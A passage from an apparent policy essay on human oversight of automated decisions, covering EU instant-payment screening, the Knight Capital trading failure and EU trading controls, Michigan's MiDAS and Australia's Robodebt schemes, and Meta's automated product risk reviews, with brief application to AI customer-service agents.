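The study's data cannot isolate the effect of daily screening. German banks mostly report regulatory problems under a code for unspecified reasons, because data protection guidelines prevent them from telling the payer more. Several other changes took effect in October 2025, including the end of a €100,000 limit on instant transfers. The study also dates daily screening to that month, although the regulation required it from January.

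In the survey that Finextra describes, which predates October, more than half of the banks reported a surge in rejected payments connected with sanctions screening, and most of these put the increase at 30–50%. This is odd if banks had already obeyed the law and stopped checking each payment against the EU's asset-freeze lists. They may have rejected payments because of other sanctions lists, or some banks may have been slow to change their systems.

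Banks still have to screen payments quickly when they cross the border of the euro payment area. *OCT Inst* (Moes, 2026) describes an optional scheme for making the European part of these transfers instant. Banks sometimes reject payments because the screening deadlines are tight, and inconsistent reason codes make it hard for customers to find out what went wrong. Banks in Spain have agreed to resend rejected payments automatically through slower channels. The payment then takes longer but still goes through, which is better for the customer than a plain refusal.

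Banks must report each year what share of payments they rejected because of asset freezes, which should provide better figures. The first reports were due on 9 April 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *What is the Instant Payments Regulation?* National authorities pass the reports to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which makes them available to the Commission but does not appear to have published EU totals. The Commission must evaluate the method by October 2028.

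### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent orders to stock exchanges. At the time, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

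The program, called SMARS, received large "parent" orders and divided them into smaller "child" orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, for example, SMARS might send ten orders for 100. SMARS contained an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to track when the exchanges had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would keep buying or selling indefinitely if activated.

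In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers reused the flag that had once activated the old Power Peg code, which they intended to replace. From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

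The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Anyone who investigated one would have had up to an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened.

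When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and rapidly sent child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so employees had to memorize them. The screen's figures also lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where these trades came from.

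Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the program kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Those servers still had the old code, so incoming orders activated Power Peg there too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices. Knight also paid $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

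People were watching Knight's system that morning, but they had no alarm, no visible limit and no instructions about when to disconnect it. They also acted on a wrong diagnosis and made the fault worse. The system nominally had a human on the loop, but a more attentive employee could not have fully overcome these problems.

### Limits, alerts and the kill function

The US market access rule was already in force when this happened. According to the SEC's order, the rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

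Knight had reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012, its chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in the live market. It had responded with measures against that particular mistake.

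The EU's rules are more specific about the controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade.

| Control in the EU regulation | How it works | The corresponding gap at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of changes (Articles 5 and 11) | A designated person authorises new trading software and reviews material changes. | Nobody checked the installation on the eighth server. |
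| Limits before trading (Articles 8 and 15) | Software blocks orders beyond set prices, values or volumes, or beyond the firm's risk thresholds. | The $2 million limit did not block anything. |
| Execution throttle (Article 15) | After a set number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated employee re-enables it. | Power Peg could repeat an order indefinitely. |
| Real-time monitoring (Article 16) | The trader and an independent risk controller watch the trading, and alerts appear within five seconds. | The monitoring screen generated no alerts. |
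| Kill function (Article 12) | The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect SMARS. |

The five-second deadline applies to the alert, but the employees who receive it need only respond "in a timely manner". The kill function cancels only orders that no exchange has executed. Knight made an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. If an alert had appeared after five seconds and someone had stopped the program a minute later, it would have completed about 96,000 trades instead of 4 million, and Knight would have lost about $11 million if losses had grown evenly. A person with a good alarm can therefore prevent most of such a loss, but only an automatic limit can stop it in the first second.

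The regulation is also meant to keep traders from weakening the limits. If a firm's controls block an order, the firm may submit it only in exceptional circumstances, for that specific trade, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from Europe's markets regulator, ESMA, distinguishes "hard blocks", which traders cannot override by themselves or evade by splitting an order, from "soft blocks", which warn them earlier. It recommends requiring traders to take an active step, such as re-entering the order's details, to pass a soft block.

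ESMA wrote the briefing after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022 and a review of firms' controls in 2024. Most firms had built limits into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing clarifies how to apply the 2017 regulation without changing it. One clarification concerns the kind of fault that occurred at Knight. Besides checking each child order, firms should check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent order.

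ESMA has also clarified that trading is algorithmic even when a trader authorises orders before they go out, since an algorithm has still determined the price, timing or quantity. A firm that has a person approve orders must therefore keep the automatic limits too.

The briefing also covers machine learning, including generative AI, which some traders use to produce signals that conventional trading software then acts on, often with no human intervention. ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of these signals when they set limits, and to watch for many small adjustments that together change how a model behaves. AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Article 14 does not apply to it.

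### Where people remain

Automating the action still leaves people with a good deal of work in both activities.

| | Instant payments | Automated trading |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Bank employees investigate customers who may be on a sanctions list. The payer reads the result of the name check and authorises the payment. | A designated person approves the software. Trading, risk and compliance staff set the limits together. |
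| During | No employee has time to intervene in a single payment. | Traders and risk controllers watch the flow of orders and can stop it. |
| After | Employees investigate suspected money laundering, and the bank reports its rejections. | Staff decide whether to re-enable a disabled system, compare the firm's records with the exchange's and investigate possible manipulation. |

During trading, people oversee the flow of orders rather than reviewing each one. According to ESMA, the head of a trading desk is not independent enough to check that desk's traders, and an IT department lacks the authority to challenge them. At Knight, the response depended mainly on the technology team.

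### From trades to AI agents

The retailer could use many of these controls for its customer-service agent. It could require a named employee to approve each new version and cap the number of files the agent sends. If the agent normally sends about 125 an hour, software might disable it at 200 until someone has found out why. This would end a loop like the one at Knight fairly quickly. Under a rule like the one for child orders, the agent's refunds to a customer who is owed €40 should not total more than €40, however many payments or helper agents it uses.

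The retailer also needs a way to cut off the agent's access and a written rule on when to do so. Like Knight's completed trades, an email the agent has already sent cannot be undone. Restoring an earlier version while the agent keeps working may also be risky, as Knight's technicians discovered.

If someone offers $5,000 for a share that traded at $50 a second earlier, software can flag the order as a probable mistake without any information about the buyer's reasons. No comparable number distinguishes a lawful file from an unlawful one. Suppose an agent sends one file to the right courier at the usual time, and the file contains customers' medical details. Limits on the number, size, destination or timing of files would not stop it. Rules about what the agent has read earlier can catch some of these cases, but they are harder to write and raise more false alarms than a price limit.

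Limits on aggregate results, such as a minimum accuracy for each age group in hiring, are more promising. But they take effect only after enough decisions have revealed a pattern, whereas a price limit can block the first bad order.

The retailer could instead use the method used for instant payments and separate questions whose answers stay the same between files from questions that depend on the particular file. An employee can settle in advance whether a courier has a valid contract, and software can then check an approved list every day. The retailer can also decide beforehand which columns a delivery file may contain. But whether a customer's free-text note reveals an illness depends on the particular file, so either software has to judge the note or the file has to wait for a person.

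An AI agent that can act in a second can usually wait, and this is where the comparison with payments and trading is weakest. Speed is the purpose of an instant payment, and the law requires it. The Spanish banks' slower channel suggests a sensible default for doubtful cases. Companies can fairly cite payments and trading as a precedent for automating actions such as cutting off an intruder, where delay does harm, but not for removing people from decisions that are fast only because software makes them.

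Trading firms also have a strong incentive to set tight limits, because their own money is at risk. Knight still failed to set them and bore the loss itself. Many users of agents lack this incentive. An employer whose agent rejects good applicants, for example, bears only part of the harm and may never learn of it, so it is likely to set looser limits than the applicants would choose.

Finally, lawmakers released banks from checking each payment, prescribed a replacement backed by heavy fines, and required figures on the results. A retailer that decides on its own to screen its couriers once a day and stop checking individual files has no such permission, and under the GDPR it remains responsible for every file that should not have gone out.

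## Automated fraud accusations in Michigan and Australia

When the EU stopped banks from checking each instant payment against its asset-freeze lists, bank employees still investigated possible matches among their customers. Two public agencies automated compliance checks with far less protection. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse people of fraud, and from 2015 to 2019 the Australian government billed welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe. Neither case involved modern AI. The programs applied fixed rules that people had written, which makes it easier to tell which part of the design caused the harm.

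### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared the earnings that unemployed people declared with the wages their employers reported. Northern Express, a local newspaper, describes a claimant named Martin who worked part-time and had to declare her pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she declared half of each payment for each week. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures didn't match, and MiDAS recorded a fraud without anyone looking at the case. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

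Other mismatches arose because the agency sometimes averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could then appear to have hidden wages in March.

A mismatch may show that someone received too much money, but fraud also requires intent, which MiDAS had no good way to establish. According to Government Technology, MiDAS decided cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including some that dated back to 2007.

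The penalty, the highest in the United States, was 400% of the amount a person was accused of obtaining by fraud, according to a document on the website of the Maryland General Assembly. The agency could immediately start collecting from the person's wages and tax refunds, and could refer the case for prosecution if the person did not pay. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to notify accused people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

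Unlike Knight Capital's faulty program, which cost the company money, MiDAS brought money in through its errors. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

### What the state's own reviews found

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later rechecked the old ones. Its first review covered 22,427 findings made by the computer alone and reversed 93% of them. The agency published the final results, which cover all the findings that nobody had appealed, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

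| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The investigators may not account for the whole difference of 41 percentage points. Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the agency did not say how much work an investigator had done on each case. A reversal rate of 44% is also far too high for a procedure that involved a person.

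These rates measure wrong accusations of fraud, including those against people who had been overpaid. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the person had received too much but had not meant to cheat. Computer-only findings made up more than three-quarters of all reversals, so this mistake was probably common among them. A person could have caught it by phoning claimants such as Martin, who could have explained her halved pay in a minute.

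### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia pays many benefits by the fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The Department of Human Services scheme popularly known as Robodebt divided these totals evenly across the period the employer had stated and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

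Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses his job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from January to June. He correctly declares that he earns nothing in those months. (The figures are invented and the benefit rule is simplified. Recipients may earn A$150 a fortnight, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents.)

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
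|---|---|---|
| Number of fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay (A$26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on his actual pay | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | None | A$75 |

With an averaged income of A$1,000, he seems to be A$850 over the limit, which reduces his benefit by A$425. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of A$5,525. The department also added a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,077.50. Averaging would have caused no error if the employer had told the tax office that he worked only until December, but employers only had to state the financial year.

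A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, examined the scheme and reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department had long compared its records with the tax office's, but had previously treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers contacted the recipients in about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. Recipients had to explain the discrepancy online, and if they didn't, the software averaged their income and raised a debt against them.

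Even people who replied could have their earnings averaged. The letter asked them to confirm their employer and annual earnings, and many did so because the total was right, without being warned that the software would then spread it over the year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averages.

### What the scheme cost

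The Australian government promised in 2020 to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. More people were accused than refunded, since some never paid. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Some recipients fell into severe debt or went without food, and a Senate committee heard evidence linking at least two suicides to the scheme.

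The government settled a class action in November 2020 for A$112 million. The claimants' lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the settlement. On 23 June 2026 a federal judge approved a further A$548.5 million, as SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. About 125,000 registered claimants share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

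In September 2026 Parliament passed a law to protect the payments from deductions, as recorded in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The payments are due before the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that financed the lawsuit is appealing against a ruling that halved its A$71 million commission.

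### A reviewer with the same faulty rule

*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online system calculated debts and notified people of them. Adding a person would not necessarily have fixed the scheme, because an officer who divides an annual income of A$26,000 by 26 fortnights also gets A$1,000. In a manual version that the department ran in 2015, employees also relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when a recipient didn't respond.

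By May 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 fraud findings made with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them, according to its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of these reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. About 20% of the remaining findings were reversed. So most of the errors made despite staff involvement came from a rule that staff were applying as intended. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator could have done the first time.

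What matters, then, is whether the reviewer investigates. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* defended Robodebt's debts as accurate on the information available and maintained that the method of calculation had not changed. What had changed, in the Ombudsman's view, was how the department established facts and what quality of information it accepted. This was a poor defence, since officers had previously used averages only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. But it does locate the loss. When the department removed its officers, it mainly lost their telephone calls and requests for payslips. (Courts looking for meaningful human involvement, as in the Uber case, have also asked about contact with the person affected.)

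Human review would have limited the damage even if reviewers had exercised no judgment, because it was slow. The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them all, so they would have had to pick the strongest cases. The software removed that limit, and the savings the government expected depended on avoiding human work.

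The scheme lacked reviewers for individual cases, but many people were in a position to stop it altogether, and several had the information they needed to do so. In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and said no new legislation was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. The Ombudsman investigated and, with substantial input from the department, endorsed the scheme's rules. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

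### Who had to prove the debt

If nobody could find out what a person had earned in a given fortnight, the department usually had no case under the old procedure, but under Robodebt it raised a debt. Recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help. Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact.

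Michigan later reversed the burden of proof. When its agency rechecked fraud findings based on quarterly averages, it cancelled them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. The agency might have had no more evidence than before, but a missing breakdown now counted against the accusation. Some of the people it cleared may well have hidden wages, but that risk seems acceptable given the 400% penalty.

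The lack of human review, the rule and the burden of proof each made the others worse, so the harm can't be divided neatly between them. In Australia the rule was probably the root cause. It was unlawful and would have produced false debts whoever applied it, though only because the department accepted silence as proof. Automation then spread the error to hundreds of thousands of people. In Michigan the lack of human review mattered more, because so many findings depended on intent, which comparing wages can't establish. Changing one factor at a time in the invented A$5,525 case makes the difference clearer.

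| Single change | Result for the man with the false debt |
|---|---|
| An officer checks the calculation but keeps the rule | He still owes A$5,525. |
| An officer asks the employer when he worked | The debt disappears if the employer answers. |
| The department must prove his actual fortnightly pay | There is no debt, even if the employer has closed. |
| He can appeal | The debt disappears if he understands it, appeals and wins. |
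| The department waits for the appeal before collecting | He keeps his money in the meantime. |

### Notice, appeal and delay

An appeal helps only people who know what to contest, and Robodebt's notices did not explain how debts were calculated. One recipient, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts*, called the A$3,154.11 debt "remarkably precise" but could not work out the figure even after obtaining the file. A single line such as "we have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year" would have shown many people the error immediately.

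In Michigan, the state auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. But appeals resolved just 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and the other 62,784 findings stood until the agency rechecked them. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from the 8% rate how many of the other findings were correct.

Australian appeals had a different weakness: they corrected individual debts but did not stop the department from averaging income. Tribunal members repeatedly set debts aside because averages alone could not prove them. The department did not take these rulings to the tribunal's higher level, and because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, other recipients could not easily learn of them. In 2019, when a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department recalculated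 it as zero, hoping to end the case. That November, in a second recipient's case, the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. An appeal system can correct thousands of errors without removing their cause, unless repeated losses on the same ground force the agency to suspend the rule.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, publication of the rules behind automated decisions, and a body with power to audit them. It also recommended that the agency identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, and that staff not pursue a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it. Michigan's agency already had a similar practice by early 2017, when it said it would continue to delay collection during appeals.

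Delaying collection would have kept rent money in people's accounts while someone found the payslips, though it would not have made any of the accusations true or spared them the shock of the letter. A pause that starts only with an appeal does not help the many people who never appeal. To protect them, the agency would have had to confirm their actual earnings before taking any money.

A pause on debt recovery also has to take effect in the software that collects the money. The Senate committee's report, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *Robodebt* (2022), describes a woman with a brain injury whose debt was under review. Her file recorded that recovery was on hold, but debt collectors kept calling. Staff first suggested that the calls were a scam, then said that the computer was making them and that nobody could override it.

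## Meta's automated product risk reviews

Michigan and Australia used software to check members of the public, and the people it wrongly accused usually found out eventually. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has automated much of the risk review for its own products. Critics mainly fear that the automated reviews will miss risks. If a feature that exposes children's data passes review, its users won't know that the review should have stopped it.

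### Reviews before 2025

Meta must review its products under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. In 2019 the FTC accused the company, then called Facebook, of violating an earlier privacy order, partly by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before the company introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users receive enough notice. The company must also record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it.

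If a product poses a "material risk", the company must write a longer report that lists any known safeguards it decided not to use and explains why. The order's examples of material risk include completely new products, products for minors, and products involving health, financial or biometric data.

Meta's reviewers also considered whether a feature could harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Meta calls its review of such content "integrity" review. In the FTC's order, "integrity" means only protecting data from corruption or unauthorised destruction. The order therefore covers the privacy of a teenager's data but not, for example, the effect of weight-loss videos on that teenager.

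An older version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes how the privacy reviews worked. Experts from several fields evaluated each project and decided what had to change before launch. Disagreements went to senior management and ultimately to the chief executive. A separate technical review then checked that developers had built the agreed safeguards. Meta reviewed an average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month at the time, and 1,400 by January 2025, according to Meta (2025).

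This system had problems too. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause* cites a 2021 assessment by the consulting firm Protiviti, which found that the key elements of the privacy programme were in place but needed "substantial additional work". The FTC proposed to stop Meta from releasing new products until an assessor confirmed that the programme had no material gaps. Meta (2024) replied that its product reviews exceeded the order's requirements and that it had addressed all the 2021 findings. The public versions of both documents omit the evidence on product reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many risks the human reviewers missed.

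### The questionnaire and the instant decision

In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, citing internal documents obtained by NPR, the US public radio network. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which would identify risks and set requirements. The team would have to verify that it had met these requirements before launch. People would still review some projects, such as those involving new risks, but the product team would decide whether to request a human review.

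Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". However, the documents showed that the company was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and integrity.

According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would remain responsible for decisions and oversight concerning EU products and user data. Allyn and Bond suggest this could partly shield EU users from the changes. But the arrangement only determines which office is responsible, and the Irish office could also use automated reviews.

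Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, answered the report in a June 2025 conversation with the privacy professionals' association IAPP. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said the company had looked for decisions that people could write down in advance, and software would now apply them. For instance, people might write rules on deleting data, and software would check a new product against them before a final human review. Any issue that the automated review flagged or did not cover would go to a person. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would initially cover privacy, safety, security, youth protection and AI governance.

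Sherman's statement describes how rules are written better than how they are applied. In a hypothetical case, a team builds a feature that guesses users' moods from how fast they type, and describes the typing speeds as "performance data". A person may have written an excellent rule on sensitive data, but the software has to determine from the team's description that the rule applies. If it gets this wrong, the system detects no violation, and no person has decided that the feature is safe.

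### What has changed since

Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company did not disclose the number, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts it at more than 100. Employees heard that the company needed fewer people in these roles because its automation had improved.

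In March 2026 Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that under the new programme the company wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs*, a more technical account by two Meta employees (Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov, 2026), reports that about half of roughly 500 requirements now rely on automated verification. Meta conducts 1,800 reviews a month, according to the current version of its *Privacy progress update*.

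| Task | Before 2025 | Plan reported by NPR in May 2025 | Meta's account in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the product | Experts spent hours gathering information and completing forms | The product team fills in a questionnaire | AI fills in key documents in advance |
| Identify the risks | Experts from several fields | An AI-driven system, in most cases | AI does a first pass in most cases, and experts check for accuracy |
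| Send a case to people | People reviewed nearly everything | The product team decides | Senior experts handle critical decisions that existing requirements may not cover |
| Confirm that safeguards work | A technical review before launch | The product team | Software, for about half of the requirements |

The best argument for the programme is that it gives experts more time for difficult cases. If Meta automates 90% of 1,800 monthly reviews, people would handle 180, down from 1,400 in early 2025. The same number of staff could then spend almost eight times as long on each case. But the job cuts reduce that gain, and Meta has not said what share of reviews it automates.

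### Who describes the product

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to make privacy a priority. He said that self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". NPR reported that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, while Meta now describes privacy as a core part of engineers' performance evaluations. Even if both are true, a team under pressure to launch still has a reason to choose the answer that brings fewer requirements.

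An honest team can also give a wrong answer. Facebook told parents that children using Messenger Kids could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. According to the FTC, a coding error undermined this promise for about a year, until July 2019. When a child on an Android device started a group chat with several contacts, the app did not check whether those contacts were approved to chat with each other. A product manager asked whether children could talk only to approved contacts would probably have said yes in good faith. A human reviewer who read only that answer would have missed the problem too.

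The Amadeus compliance tool had the same weakness, since it did not check whether managers' answers were true. Software is more useful here when it tests the product itself. Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov make this case by imagining a company that asks programmers to fill in a questionnaire and send screenshots to prove their code passes its tests. They write that only "a maniac" would do this, because a computer can run the tests. For a requirement such as deleting data on request, an automated test is better evidence than a manager's answer.

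However, testing for one requirement can't show that the system should have imposed another. The typing-speed feature could pass every deletion test and still lack safeguards for sensitive data. Having AI fill in the documents may help if it reads the code and notices something the team left out. But if the team accepts the completed form without reading it closely and the automated review relies on it, a mistake in the form can pass through both steps.

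### Who decides what counts as low risk

Meta's promise to automate only low-risk decisions is somewhat circular, because a large part of a review's purpose is to estimate the risk. Someone or something has to make a first estimate before the review, with less information than the review would provide.

In the plan NPR described, product teams could ask for a human review. That helps when a team is worried about its own project, but it leaves the choice to people who may want to avoid a delay. In Meta's later account, human review depends more on whether existing requirements cover a new product. When they don't, as with some AI products, senior experts decide what to do and turn their decision into a new requirement.

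This should work reasonably well for products that are obviously new, but less well for small changes to familiar ones. In another invented example, Instagram changes how it ranks suggested contacts, and teenagers begin to appear more often in the suggestions shown to adult strangers. The feature uses the same data as before, so existing requirements might seem to cover it. A reviewer who asked how an adult might abuse the change could see the danger, but the case would reach that reviewer only if the team or the software had already flagged a possible problem.

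The FTC's order requires Meta to write a report on a product for minors even if the company considers the product insignificant, but it does not require a person to carry out the review. Its rule on outside apps mentions "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans", while its rule on Meta's own products mentions neither. Automating the reviews therefore probably doesn't in itself violate the order, as long as they still assess what the order requires. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, by contrast, explicitly requires meaningful human intervention in certain decisions.

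In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, makes the broader objection that AI reproduces patterns from its training and so cannot identify new risks (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025). It adds that an AI system trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to accept the same harms. EPIC also thinks a good assessment has to consider who will use a product and in what social setting, which a technical check can miss.

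A capable model can suggest ways to abuse a contact-ranking feature, including ways nobody at Meta has considered, so the claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong. Sherman also described software that applies written rules, which is different from a model that imitates old approvals. But EPIC's worry about repeating past mistakes also applies to written rules. When Meta turns one lenient decision into a requirement, the software can apply it to every similar product afterwards.

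One of EPIC's examples shows that human review can fail too. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, along with its chief ethicist, had approved an internal policy that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Software enforcing that policy would have passed such a chatbot. Human reviewers might have passed it too, but they could have objected to the policy. A Meta employee close to the reviews described that role to NPR: "We provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong."

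Some critics still see a role for automation in the reviews. Krieger saw room for more of it but thought quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company will need more AI if it wants both speed and quality, with people checking the AI's work.

### Who checks the approvals

Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects no person has assessed, which is where anything the software missed would be. Meta does not appear to have published how many decisions it audits, how it chooses them or how often the auditors disagree with the software.

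Protti's statement that experts are "double checking for accuracy" doesn't specify how much they check, or when. There is a human in the loop if they examine every automated first pass before launch. Otherwise, most products may reach users after only an automated review.

Under the FTC order, the outside assessor's findings may not rely primarily on what Meta's managers assert, and each assessment must identify the evidence behind it, including any sampling and testing. When Meta changes a safeguard partway through an assessment period, the assessor must evaluate the new version separately. The first period ended in April 2021, and later ones last two years. Unless the schedule has changed, the first full period since Meta rolled out automated reviews in spring 2025 will end in April 2027, with a report due within 60 days.

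The public may not learn much from Facebook's privacy assessments. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the first one was heavily redacted when MLex obtained it. EPIC wants the law to require companies to publish their risk assessments so that outside experts can examine them.

### Figures that would settle the dispute

Protti writes that the programme delivers "dramatically better outcomes", but he gives no figures on outcomes. The most useful figure would be the miss rate. To measure it, independent experts could review a random sample of automated approvals without seeing the software's conclusions, then do the same for projects that people approved under the old system. The samples would have to contain similar kinds of project, since the manual system also handled the difficult ones. The experts would need access to the products and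 their code, or they would repeat any errors in the forms.

Meta could also publish the percentage of launches later found to have caused serious problems, separately for products approved by software and by people. If 12 of 1,200 launches caused problems before and 18 of 1,800 do now, the total has risen by half but the rate is still 1%. The figures would also need to account for better detection, because a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them. Some harms, such as effects on teenagers' mental health, may take years to appear and be difficult to trace to one feature.

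Experts could test the claim about low-risk decisions by judging which projects in the sample should have gone to a person. If they would have escalated 5% of the projects that the software approved alone, the software would be missing about 80 such projects a month, assuming 90% automation and the volume Meta reports.

Some of the necessary records should already exist, because the FTC's order requires Meta to give its chief executive and the assessor a quarterly report listing all its privacy review decisions. The FTC can obtain these reports on request, so it could draw a sample of approvals without waiting for the 2027 assessment.

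## Approval prompts in coding agents

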